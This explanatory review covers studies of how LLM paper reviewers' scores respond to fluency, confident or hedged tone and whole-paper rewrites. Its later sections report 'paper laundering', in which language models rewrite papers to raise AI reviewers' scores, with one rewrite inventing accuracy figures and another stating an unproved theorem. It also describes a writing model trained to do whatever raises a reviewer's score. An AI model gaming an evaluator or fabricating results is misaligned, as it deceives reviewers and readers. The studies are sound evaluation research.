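# Sensitivity of language-model paper reviewers to polish, length and confident tone

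## How language models score papers, and how presentation is tested

Journals and conferences rely on peer review, in which specialists read a submitted paper and advise on whether to publish it. Large language models (LLMs) now do some of that reading. An LLM reviewer is a model prompted to read a paper and return a written review, usually with scores. Much of the interest in LLM reviewers comes from the volume of submissions. The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence received more than 30,000 for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, as Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). Review scores should depend on what the authors did and found, and researchers have begun to test how much LLM reviewers' scores depend instead on how the paper is written.

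### From manuscript to score

An LLM reviewer receives a paper as a PDF, as extracted text, or both. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave the model each manuscript as a compiled PDF. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) converted each paper to text, keeping tables, equations and figure captions but removing the figures, the authors' names and everything after the references. The AAAI system used both formats. The format limits what an experiment can detect, because a model that sees only plain text cannot respond to page layout or the appearance of figures.

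The model receives the paper with instructions, usually adapted from a conference's reviewer guidelines. Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the model that it was reviewing for a leading machine-learning conference, defined four criteria and described every point on the rating scale. The model returned strengths, weaknesses and suggestions, then sub-scores from 1 to 4 for soundness, significance, evidence and clarity, a confidence score from 1 to 5, and an overall score from 1 to 10. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), whose 2026 submissions supply the test papers for much of this work, uses three sub-scores. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) describes soundness as whether the claims are adequately supported and the results technically correct, presentation as how clearly the paper communicates,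 and contribution as whether it offers new and valuable knowledge.

Researchers choose a threshold to turn an overall score into a decision. Macharla Vasu and colleagues set theirs at 4.5, between the scores they labelled marginally below acceptance (4) and borderline or weak accept (5). Li and colleagues counted any score of 6 or more as a weak accept. Conferences apply neither threshold, because their committees decide after reading and discussing several reviews.

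The same score also means different things from different models. When six models scored the same 504 papers under the same instructions, Macharla Vasu and colleagues got an average of 3.55 from GPT-5.5 and 8.02 from Qwen3 VL. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez compared three other models with human reviewers on 300 papers. Human ratings ranged from 0 to 10, but no model used either end of the scale. All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but none separated the papers ICLR had picked for talks from those it had picked for posters, though human ratings clearly differed between the two groups. Li and colleagues found that a strict prompt lowered overall scores by 1.36 points on average. A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without other scores from the same model under the same prompt.

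### Where the scores are used

At conferences, LLM reviewers mostly serve as an aid, at least officially. For its 2026 conference, AAAI used an LLM system to review all 22,977 papers that reached the full review phase. The system assessed each paper in five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance), could run code and search the web, and criticised and revised its own draft. Its reviews listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score or recommendation, and they supplemented at least two human reviews per paper without replacing any. In 2025, ICLR used an LLM to comment on human reviewers' drafts. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews.

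Unofficial use is harder to detect and probably affects scores more. Baumann and colleagues used labels from a detection tool that classed 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, or 21%, as AI-generated. This figure is an estimate because detectors make mistakes. Every ICLR review includes a rating, whether a person or an AI wrote it. ICLR allowed reviewers to use LLMs that year. NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, banned their use for the core reviewing tasks in 2025.

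Systems that write papers automatically often score them with no human review alongside. The best known, The AI Scientist, generates ideas, runs experiments, writes the manuscript and then reviews it. As *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes, the model writes five separate reviews following the NeurIPS guidelines, and a further call, acting as senior reviewer, weighs them and decides whether to accept the paper. To validate this process, the researchers compared its decisions with ICLR's. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected papers, was 69% for papers up to 2024 and 66% for papers from 2025, which could not have been in the model's training data. Human reviewers also had a balanced accuracy of 66% in a 2021 NeurIPS consistency experiment.

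However, the automated reviewer accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that ICLR had rejected, while the corresponding human rate was 17%. For a filter, wrongly accepting a paper is worse than wrongly rejecting one. Yamada and colleagues then used the reviewer to compare versions of their system and concluded that newer underlying models produce better papers. That may well be true, but newer models may also write more persuasively, and an overall score cannot distinguish a better paper from a more persuasive one.

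Others use automated scores to compare systems. *FARS* (2026), which describes another automated research system, reports a mean of 5.00 for its own 165 papers against 2.74 for 110 papers from earlier systems, all scored by one LLM reviewer, and cautions that such a reviewer has its own biases. For *MLReplicate* (2026), a benchmark for research systems, three automated reviewers assessed 37 machine-written papers before human experts did. CycleResearcher, which *Paper Pilot* (2026) discusses among related systems, uses the reviewing model's feedback to train the writing model through reinforcement learning, so the writing model learns to do whatever raises the score.

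### Separating presentation from content

A paper's presentation is its wording, tone, emphasis, order, length and layout, while its content is the methods, data, results and reasoning it reports. Reviewers may properly judge both, since a paper that specialists cannot follow is of little use to them, and conference forms score clarity for that reason. Li and colleagues accept this, but they are concerned about wording that changes the judgement of a paper's merit without changing the science. If an author only replaces "the results suggest" with "the results clearly demonstrate", a slightly higher clarity score might be defensible, but a higher soundness score is not, because the method and data have not changed.

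Sub-scores can reveal when presentation affects a model's judgment of a paper's substance. Macharla Vasu and colleagues rewrote papers to vary either the fluency of the English or the confidence of the claims. Greater fluency raised clarity scores for four of six models and had little effect on scores for soundness, significance and evidence, as would be expected of a fair reviewer. Confident wording raised scores for soundness, significance and evidence in all six models.

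Confidence may not be purely a matter of presentation. Hedges, words such as "may" and "suggests" that weaken a claim's certainty, can reflect authors' doubts about their own result, and boosters such as "clearly" and "demonstrates" can reflect their confidence in it. A reviewer who marks down a heavily hedged paper might simply be taking the authors at their word. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried to address this by instructing the rewriting model to keep the scope and evidence of every claim fixed. They then checked the results with AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency between two texts, with a maximum of 1. The cautious versions scored lowest, at 0.895, which rose to 0.935 once the researchers removed hedges and boosters. Hedging therefore seems to change meaning slightly, and even this careful experiment could not fully separate tone from claim. Hedging is a weak reason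 to lower a soundness score, however, because a more modest claim resting on the same experiments is, if anything, better supported.

### Why the same paper has to be scored twice

Comparing the scores of more and less polished papers can't isolate the effect of style because, as Li and colleagues point out, stronger papers often have more polished and confident writing. Polished papers probably would score higher, but a high score might reflect either the strength of the paper or the polish of its writing.

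The usual check on LLM reviewers is agreement with human judgement, which can also confuse good prose with good research. If the two usually go together, a model that scored only the prose could still agree with a committee fairly often. In the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the average of the human reviewers more closely than a held-out human reviewer's did (0.882 against 0.835, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the model still gave higher scores to confidently worded versions of the same papers.

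A paired comparison removes the problem. Researchers make a content-preserving rewrite of a paper, which is meant to change only the presentation. The same model scores both versions under the same instructions, and the researchers subtract one score from the other. Because both versions report the same research, its quality cancels out. For each feature they studied, Li and colleagues made two rewrites of the same original, one to increase the feature and one to decrease it. Language models also make changes nobody asked for when they rewrite a text, and comparing the two rewrites with each other cancels part of the effect of those changes.

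Pairing each paper with a rewritten version does not guarantee that the two have the same content. Li and colleagues told the rewriting model to preserve the scientific meaning, but let it edit captions, tables and the discussion of results throughout. Their automatic checks covered structural items such as citations, equations and code, so a sentence that claimed more than the original could pass.

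### Reading the results of a paired comparison

In an invented example, researchers prepare 100 papers in two versions, A (confident) and B (cautious). Thirty papers score one point higher in version A, ten score one point higher in version B, and sixty tie. The score shift, which is the mean difference in overall score, is (30 × 1 − 10 × 1) / 100 = 0.2 points. The preference ratio, which is the number of papers that score higher in version A divided by the number that score higher in version B, is 30 / 10 = 3.0.

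Ties count in the score shift but not in the ratio, so the same ratio can occur with different shifts. With three papers higher in A, one higher in B and 96 ties, the ratio would still be 3.0 while the shift would be 0.02. The ratio also doesn't reflect the size of each difference. If the ten papers that did better in version B had each scored three points higher there, the ratio would still be 3.0, but the shift would be zero.

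The sign test calculates how likely a split at least as lopsided as the observed one, in either direction, would be if the wording made no difference. It excludes ties and assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to prefer either version of each remaining paper. The probability is about 0.002 for a split of 30 to 10 and about 0.63 for a split of 3 to 1. Both splits have the same ratio, so a preference ratio is hard to interpret without the number of untied papers.

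A score change matters most to an author when it changes whether the paper is accepted. A decision flip occurs when two versions of one paper fall on opposite sides of the acceptance threshold. At a threshold of 4.5, a change from 4 to 5 flips the decision, but an equally large change from 6 to 7 does not, because both scores are above the threshold. If twelve of the thirty papers in the example go from 4 in version B (cautious) to 5 in version A (confident), and two of the ten go the other way, then 12% of all papers are accepted only when the wording is confident and 2% only when it is cautious. The number of flips depends heavily on how close a model's scores are to the threshold. In the experiments of Macharla Vasu and colleagues, Qwen3 VL also favoured confident wording, but its scores averaged near 8 and it almost never flipped a decision.

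Noise affects all of these measures. A model writes its review by sampling from probable next words, so two reviews of an identical file can end in different scores. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each of six models review ten papers ten times. The standard deviation of a single paper's scores was about half a point for four of the models and 1.24 points for the noisiest. Noise alone flips some accept-or-reject decisions, in both directions at similar rates, so the evidence of an effect is the difference between the two rates. When the researchers varied only fluency, GLM 4.7 accepted just the more fluent version of 12.0% of papers and just the less fluent version of 12.2%, a negligible difference.

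Averaging over many papers reduces noise. If a single review's score has standard deviation σ, the difference between two independent reviews has standard deviation σ√2, and the mean difference over n papers has standard deviation σ√(2/n). For 504 papers, that is about 0.03 points when σ is 0.5 and 0.08 points when σ is 1.24. A score shift of 0.2 is therefore too small to distinguish from noise in any one paper but easy to detect across five hundred. Repetition reduces only chance variation, however. The AI Scientist averages five reviews of each paper, which steadies the score, but if the model gives higher scores to confident wording, all five reviews will tend to do so and the average will keep the error. Mixing models may not help much either. Baumann and colleagues found that the scores of different LLM reviewers correlated at 0.49 with one another and at only 0.15 with human scores.

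Random variation in scores can also look like an effect of rewriting. Li and colleagues found that papers a model first scored low tended to score higher after a rewrite, and papers it first scored high tended to score lower. Some of this would happen by chance, because a paper whose first score was unluckily low will on average score higher the second time, even if it isn't rewritten. Comparing two rewrites of the same paper with each other avoids this problem.

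### Human reviewers and language

Wording may also affect human reviewers. Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020), in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, asked scholars to rate the scientific quality of four short abstracts, some in standard academic English and some in a comprehensible but non-native-like version with the same content. The non-standard versions received lower ratings (p = 0.048). However, only 53 scholars rated at least one abstract, and half the participants saw only standard English because of a survey error. Among scholars who rated all four abstracts, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.18), and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

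## Fluent English and confident tone

Politzer-Ahles and colleagues tested only short abstracts, which they reworded by hand. A language model can rewrite hundreds of full papers, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues used one to study how fluent a paper's English is and how certain its authors sound. Either feature could disadvantage some researchers. Gustavo Saposnik and colleagues (2014) found that papers submitted to the journal *Stroke* from non-English-speaking countries received lower priority scores and were accepted less often, even after adjustment for other factors. The two features overlap, because second-language writers tend to use a narrower range of expressions for certainty and doubt.

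### Four versions of each paper

The researchers randomly chose 12 accepted and 12 rejected ICLR 2026 submissions from each of 21 subject areas, for a total of 504 papers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rewrote every paper four times. It worked on one section at a time without seeing the others, so that it could not carry material between them.

Two versions varied the English. The instructions for the native-like version called for a wider academic vocabulary and more varied set phrases and sentence structure. Those for the non-native-like version called for the reverse, but ruled out spelling mistakes, grammatical errors and anything resembling caricature. Both versions had to be good enough for an international conference.

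The other two versions varied the tone. The confident version used fewer hedges and more boosters, and the hedged version did the opposite. Claude Opus 5 had to leave the strength and scope of every scientific claim as they were, and it could not make statements about other people's work sound more or less certain. All four sets of instructions also required it to keep every number, citation and technical term, and to keep the length about the same. An invented sentence shows the kind of change involved:

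| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | The results suggest that pruning reduces memory use without lowering accuracy. |
| Native-like | The results suggest that pruning curbs memory use with no attendant loss of accuracy. |
| Non-native-like | The results suggest that pruning reduces the use of memory and does not reduce accuracy. |
| Confident | The results demonstrate that pruning reduces memory use without lowering accuracy. |
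| Hedged | The results seem to suggest that pruning may reduce memory use without lowering accuracy. |

Of the sentences that the researchers could match to the original, between 57% (native-like) and 80% (confident) were unchanged.

Six models then reviewed the papers, one version at a time. Three were commercial (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and three had open weights (Gemma 3, Qwen3 VL and GLM 4.7). The researchers chose models whose training data ended before 2026, so that none could have learned which papers ICLR had accepted.

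### Checks on the rewrites

The rewrites differed as intended. Native-like versions scored higher than non-native-like ones on standard measures of vocabulary diversity (63.9 against 58.0, with the originals at 60.8), advanced vocabulary and textual complexity. Confident versions had 3.2 boosters per 1,000 words, compared with 1.9 in the originals and 0.7 in the hedged versions.

The hedged rewrite changed the number of hedges far more than the confident rewrite did, apparently because the originals had few to remove. The originals had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6. In a 6,000-word paper, that is about nine, five and 82 hedges respectively.

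To check that each rewrite kept the original content, the researchers compared passages of the two using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Average similarity was at least 0.997 for every version, where 1 means identical. A comparison of words and word pairs gave at least 0.992. These results are good evidence that the topics and technical terms stayed the same, but neither measure is well suited to detecting a change in the strength of a claim. Replacing "suggests" with "demonstrates" in a long passage would hardly change either score. AlignScore is more sensitive to such changes.

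### Noise between repeated reviews

When the models reviewed ten papers repeatedly, Gemini 3.5 Flash's scores varied most, followed by those of GLM 4.7, which had a standard deviation of 0.85. In the main experiment, these two models scored the two versions of a paper at least two points apart in 28–37% of cases, while each of the other four did so in at most 9%.

Most of the difference between Gemini's scores for the two versions of a paper was probably random. The scores differed by 1.20 points on average when only the fluency varied and by 1.23 when the tone varied. If Gemini's scores are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.24, two reviews of the same file would differ by about 1.4 points on average. For GLM 4.7, the same calculation gives just under 1 point, but the observed differences were 1.29 and 1.36. Rewording may raise GLM's scores for some papers and lower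 them for others, or ten papers may have been too few to measure its random variation well.

*APRES* (2026), which describes a system for revising and evaluating papers, reports that LLM review committees run twice on the same papers reached more consistent decisions than human committees, though consistent reviewers can still be biased.

### Native-like and non-native-like English

The table gives the main results for each reviewer. A preference ratio above 1 means the native-like or confident version scored higher more often than its counterpart. The last two columns show the two kinds of decision flip at an acceptance threshold of 4.5.

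| LLM reviewer | Preference ratio, native-like to non-native-like | Preference ratio, confident to hedged | Score shift, confident minus hedged | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 0.14 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 7.0 | 0.41 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.22 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 0.51 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
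| Qwen3 VL | 1.1 | 3.7 | 0.31 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.78 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

Native-like English made almost no difference to the overall score. None of the six ratios was statistically significant, and the two versions' average scores matched to one decimal place for every reviewer except GLM 4.7, whose averages were 6.2 and 6.1. Li and colleagues similarly found that making vocabulary and syntax more or less sophisticated changed average scores by less than 0.02 points.

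GPT-5.5 may be a partial exception. It accepted only the native-like version for 6.2% of papers (about 31) and only the non-native-like version for 3.0% (about 15). The researchers describe the flips as largely balanced, which is true of the other five models.

This null result might only mean that the rewrites were too subtle for the models to notice. To check, Macharla Vasu and colleagues ran a control on 126 of the papers with a prompt that told the reviewers to give substantial weight to linguistic style and presentation. GPT-5.5 then scored the native-like version higher 6.8 times as often, Claude Sonnet 4.6 4.3 times, Gemma 3 2.9 times and Gemini 3.5 Flash 2.2 times. These four models could evidently tell the versions apart, but under the normal prompt the difference did not affect their overall scores. The control is less informative about Qwen3 VL and GLM 4.7, which showed no significant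 preference even when told to weigh style.

The control prompt also left out the review criteria and the rating scale, so it differed from the normal prompt in more than one way. Still, a missing rating scale seems unlikely to favour native-like English in particular.

Evidence from unaltered papers is consistent with this. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, compared the scores of four models with human ratings for 7,083 submissions to ICLR 2024. They grouped the papers into thirds by the share of authors from English-speaking countries. After adjustment for other features of the papers, the gap between model and human scores differed by at most 0.065 points on a ten-point scale between the top and bottom thirds. The only statistically significant difference, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, went against papers with a higher share of these authors. This evidence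 is weak, because an author's country is a poor guide to their first language, and the gap would not show a bias that models and human reviewers shared equally.

The finding also covers only a narrow range of English. A capable language model wrote the non-native-like versions in grammatical, professional prose. The experiment did not include manuscripts with frequent errors or confusing sentences, which might fare worse.

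### Confident and hedged versions

Tone had a much larger effect. All six reviewers scored the confident version higher more often than the hedged one, and every difference was statistically significant. The ratio was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored the confident version higher on 40% of papers, the hedged version higher on 6%, and the two equally on the rest.

Which model is most sensitive depends on the measure. GLM 4.7 had the largest score shift, at 0.78 points, but a ratio of only 2.9. Gemini had a larger score shift than GPT-5.5, although its ratio of 1.3 suggests almost no sensitivity. Random variation adds wins to both sides, which pulls a noisy model's ratio towards 1. GPT-5.5 gave both versions the same score for 72% of papers, so a small shift in a few papers was enough to produce a ratio of 2.7.

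Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version but not the hedged one for 21.0% of papers (about 106), and did the reverse for 2.8% (about 14). Its average scores were close to the acceptance threshold, so a change in tone was more likely to flip its decision. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL scored nearly every paper above the threshold, so their decisions rarely flipped.

The confident versions scored higher among both accepted and rejected ICLR papers for all six models, and every difference was statistically significant except Gemini's on rejected papers. Shortening the review prompt made little difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model tested with different prompts. On 126 papers, its ratio was 9.0 with the normal prompt, and 8.8 and 7.4 with shorter versions. The ratio fell to 4.0 when the prompt told it to weigh style, although confident versions still won.

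Varying English and tone together confirmed that tone matters more. Claude Opus 5 wrote versions of 126 papers in each combination of native-like or non-native-like English and hedged or confident tone. All six reviewer models scored the confident version in non-native-like English above the hedged version in native-like English more often than the reverse, and the difference was significant for four of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 24% of papers and the hedged one higher for 4%.

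With tone held constant, native-like English had a significant effect in one of twelve comparisons. GPT-5.5 scored confident papers higher when their English was also native-like (13% of papers against 4%). If English had no effect, twelve independent tests would produce at least one significant result up to 46% of the time. But this result matches GPT-5.5's uneven flips in the main experiment, so that model may have a small preference for native-like English.

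### Effects on the written review

Authors and committees also read the text of a review, and some conference systems provide text without a score. Macharla Vasu and colleagues therefore had another model, Gemma 4, mark each passage of praise or criticism in the reviews and sort it into one of 16 categories, such as methodology, novelty and presentation. They checked that every marked phrase appeared in the review.

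Reviews of the versions in native-like English criticised presentation less often (by 2.4 percentage points) and praised it more often (by 3.0 points). Comments on presentation improved more for the confident versions, which also received more favourable comments on methodology, theory and contribution. An area chair, who weighs a paper's reviews, would therefore read more praise of the same method because the paper was written more confidently.

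Changes in comments on presentation were almost unrelated to changes in the overall score (a correlation of 0.04), but the overall score did track the share of positive comments (0.81). This correlation can't show whether the comments led to the score or both came from the same general impression, but it does mean that hiding the score from a committee would not hide the effect of tone.

### Hedging penalty or confidence reward

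The researchers summarise their results as showing that LLM reviewers reward confident rhetoric. But a score gap between confident and hedged versions could come from confidence raising scores, hedging lowering them, or both. To find out, the researchers also had the six models score the unmodified originals. The average scores are below, with those for the fluency rewrites given to one decimal place.

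| LLM reviewer | Original | Native-like / non-native-like | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.6 / 3.6 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.5 / 4.5 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.7 / 4.7 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | 7.2 / 7.2 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.0 / 8.0 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.2 / 6.1 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six reviewers scored the hedged versions significantly lower than the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals, by 0.07 and 0.12 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored them significantly lower.

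The originals are an imperfect baseline because they differ from the rewrites in more than tone. The rewrites omit every mention of an appendix, as instructed. An original could still refer to proofs or extra experiments in an appendix, and a reviewer might give it credit for them, even though the reviewers saw no appendices for any version. Gemini's average fell from 5.29 for the originals to about 4.7 for the native-like, non-native-like and confident versions, so the drop probably comes from the rewriting and not from the confident tone.

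The native-like and non-native-like versions make a better baseline. They went through the same process, also lost their mentions of appendices, and have roughly as many boosters as the originals and at most slightly more hedges. The confident versions scored within about 0.1 points of them for every reviewer. The hedged versions scored lower for every reviewer, by about 0.1 points for GPT-5.5 and about 0.8 for GLM 4.7. The penalty for heavy hedging is therefore better supported than any reward for confidence. The clearest exception is GPT-5.5, whose scores rose with confidence and fell with hedging by the same small amount.

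Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21.0% of papers only in their confident version, but for the same reason this figure does not estimate how much authors could gain by sounding surer. It comes from comparing the confident versions with versions that had about nine times the usual number of hedges. The ordinary papers were already much closer to the confident versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them slightly higher than the confident ones.

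The experiment was also better able to detect a penalty for hedging than a reward for confidence, because the hedged rewrite added twelve hedges per 1,000 words while the confident rewrite removed less than one. A paper that began with many more hedges might score higher if they were removed. The researchers also did not test small increases in hedging. The native-like versions happened to contain 2.3 hedges per 1,000 words, against 1.5 in the non-native-like ones, and did not score lower, so a slightly more cautious style may do little to lower scores.

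To separate hedges from boosters, Macharla Vasu and colleagues made further versions of all 504 papers using fixed rules that inserted or deleted words from a list. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored them:

| Change | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosters removed from the confident version | 14% / 15% | 14% / 23% | 28% / 31% |
| Hedges added to the confident version | 7% / 23% | 6% / 39% | 26% / 40% |
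| Boosters added to the hedged version | 7% / 21% | 12% / 23% | 22% / 37% |

Each cell gives the share of papers whose edited version scored higher, then the share whose unedited version did. Removing boosters made a significant difference only for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding hedges lowered scores for all three models, which is consistent with a penalty for hedging. However, adding boosters to the hedged version also lowered scores for all three, and for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the effect was about as large as that of adding hedges to the confident version.

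One explanation is that a text full of both "clearly" and "may" reads as inconsistent. Another is that inserting words by rule makes prose clumsy, and the reviewers marked it down for that. If so, awkward writing also explains part of the apparent penalty for added hedges. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 reacted clearly more strongly to added hedges than to added boosters. The comparison with the fluency rewrites is better evidence of a hedging penalty, because a language model wrote all of those versions in full sentences.

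Studies outside peer review have found similar patterns. In an experiment from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently" to answers and asked five models to judge whether the answers were correct. Most models favoured answers with no such phrase, followed by confident ones and then unsure ones. Llama 3 8B, a small model, accepted 95.0% of one set of correct answers when they had no phrase, 90.1% when they sounded certain and 47.8% when they sounded unsure. For the larger Llama 3 70B, uncertainty lowered the figure only from 94.8% to 91.8%. The phrases did not sway human judges. The models tested are now old, but their ordering of the three kinds of answer resembles how Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash ordered papers.

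*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) reports that models rating job interviews scored hedged answers about a fifth lower than confident ones on average (2.61 against 3.28). This again compares hedged with confident answers, so it cannot separate a penalty for hedging from a reward for confidence. In peer review, Li and colleagues found that cautious framing of a paper's novelty or scope lowered scores more than assertive framing raised them, and warned that LLM reviewers may penalise appropriately cautious writing.

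### Whether hedging changes the claim

This matters less if the hedged versions did make weaker claims. The rewriting instructions asked for more expressions of uncertainty and also for claims of unchanged strength. These requests partly conflict, because in many sentences the expression of certainty is part of the claim. For example, "pruning may reduce memory use" and "pruning reduces memory use" would be wrong under different circumstances.

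Macharla Vasu and colleagues illustrate their method with passages from their own paper, which show the difficulty of changing tone without changing meaning. The original says that a rewrite "should preserve the scientific content". The confident version says that it "preserves the scientific content", which turns a requirement into a claim of success. Elsewhere, the original says that papers "differ" in content, and the confident version says that they "invariably differ". The hedged version says that the problem is hard "in part because" papers differ, which implies other reasons. A careful reader could reasonably notice these small changes in meaning.

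The researchers used AlignScore to estimate how closely the rewrites of the 504 papers matched the originals in meaning, averaging the scores from original to rewrite and from rewrite to original. The confident versions scored 0.965 and the hedged ones 0.895. Deleting the listed hedges and boosters left the confident score unchanged and raised the hedged score enough to close a little over half of the gap. The rest must come from other changes. Likely candidates are phrases such as "in part because" and "seeking to", which weaken a statement but don't appear on most lists of hedges.

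A paper that hedges its claims may deserve a lower score for significance, since a possible improvement is worth less to the field than an established one. Confident wording also raised the scores for soundness and evidence, which this reasoning does not justify, because the experiments were the same in both versions.

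## Papers rewritten whole by a language model

Macharla Vasu and colleagues changed one feature of a paper at a time. An author who wants a better score would more likely have a language model rewrite the whole manuscript, which would change many features at once. Baumann and colleagues tested such rewrites in their position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They use "paper laundering" to mean a cosmetic rewrite that raises an AI reviewer's score without improving the science.

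### One automatic rewrite per paper

The researchers picked 60 ICLR 2026 papers at random and had an LLM reviewer score each one. They then gave each manuscript and its review to a language model, which rewrote the whole paper in one step. The model had to keep every figure and table and stay within about 5% of the original length. No person checked the rewrite before the LLM reviewer scored it. Each rewrite cost about $0.25.

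They repeated this with four sets of instructions, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5), for 24 combinations in all. On average the rewritten papers scored 0.45 points higher on the ten-point scale, and the gain was significant at the 0.001 level in nearly every combination. The design is a good test of whether the gain depends on a particular model or set of instructions, but a weaker test of whether it would hold for other papers, because all 24 combinations used the same 60 papers.

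On this experiment's rating scale, 4 means marginally below the acceptance threshold and 6 means marginally above it. A gain of 0.45 points is a little under a quarter of that distance, so it would mostly matter for papers near the threshold. The LLM reviewers also gave higher scores than the human reviewers, who averaged 4.3, compared with 7.3 for GPT-5.1 and 6.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Every reviewer raised more scores than it lowered, but the GPT reviewers tended to raise them by more than Claude did. GPT-5.4 was the more effective rewriter with all three reviewers. Baumann and colleagues say the gap between reviewers is consistent with self-preference, a model's tendency to favour text from itself or similar models. However, GPT models did all the rewriting, so the gap could equally mean that GPT reviewers respond more strongly to any rewriting.

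### What the rewriting model changed

Some of the rewrites changed the papers' content, so the 0.45-point gain does not measure the effect of presentation alone. Baumann and colleagues first counted changes in wording. The average rewrite added 52.4 hedging words and removed 29.4, a net increase of about 23. It also added 33.5 emphasis words, such as "strong" and "robust", and removed 23.0, a net increase of about ten.

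The extra hedges are surprising because Macharla Vasu and colleagues found a penalty for heavy hedging. Their hedged papers contained far more hedges, though, and the two studies may have counted different words. Still, if the rewritten papers were more cautious by this count, a more confident tone is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

Baumann and colleagues then read five papers chosen at random from those that had gained at least one point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one rewrite reported invented accuracy figures for an experiment nobody had run, and another stated a new theorem without a proof. They also found added interpretations that the experiments did not support. Because they read only papers with large gains, their sample can't show how common such additions were among the other papers, or whether the additions caused the gains.

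A reviewer that gives credit for an invented experiment has failed to detect a fabrication, and a human reading the same PDF could easily make the same mistake. This is a different weakness from preferring a certain style, because the invented experiment changes the paper's content. The average gain of 0.45 points combines the effects of both weaknesses.

### Rewriting under tighter limits

Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) make the same criticism in *Review Arcade*. They point out that the instructions in the 60-paper experiment did not restrict the model to cosmetic changes and may have encouraged substantial ones. They ran their own test on 984 papers submitted in 2024 and 2025 to ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing platform of the main computational linguistics conferences. An open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B, acted as both reviewer and editor over ten rounds.

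One set of instructions resembled those of Baumann and colleagues but left out the parts that could lead to substantive changes. Another forbade such changes, and a third allowed the model to do anything, including fabricate results. The researchers also had the model review the unedited papers ten times to see how much scores vary by chance. The table compares each paper's last score with its first.

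| Instructions to the editing model | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 28% | 45% | 27% | −0.03 |
| Similar to the 60-paper experiment | 25% | 44% | 31% | 0.07 |
| Cosmetic changes only | 22% | 42% | 36% | 0.20 |
| Anything allowed, including fabrication | 28% | 36% | 36% | 0.10 |

Hatzel and colleagues report in their abstract that editing raised the scores of 36% of papers, but 27% scored higher with no editing. The reviewer, Qwen3.6-35B, is noisy. When it reviewed the same papers three times with the same instructions, its three scores were not all the same for 79% of them. The balance between gains and losses is better evidence of an effect. After cosmetic editing, scores rose for 36% of papers and fell for 22%, whereas without editing the two groups were almost equal. The effect was larger for rejected papers, with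 scores rising for 42% and falling for 19%.

The instructions closest to those of the 60-paper experiment produced no significant gain. Hatzel and colleagues had set a strict threshold of 0.001, though, and the result (p = 0.012) would have passed the usual one of 0.05. Their study was also not a direct replication, because they used a different model, which made individual edits where GPT-5.4 had rewritten the whole paper, and scored on a five-point scale. It does show that a small gain is possible under instructions that forbid changes to the substance. Allowing the model to fabricate did not produce a larger gain. The researchers suggest that the invented material may have contradicted the rest of the paper, or that the model's safeguards kept it from inventing much.

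Effects in other controlled studies are also smaller when a single feature is changed than when everything is rewritten. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that confident wording added little or nothing to the scores of the unmodified originals. Li and colleagues, who varied several features of presentation separately, found that the way a paper frames its evidence mattered more than most of the others. Rewriting a whole paper can change all of these features at once, so a larger gain is unsurprising but harder to attribute to any one of them. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, found that changes to presentation alone raised scores by 1.21 points on average, but the gains levelled off when a paper's weaknesses were real gaps in its experiments.

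### Whether rewriting improves the paper

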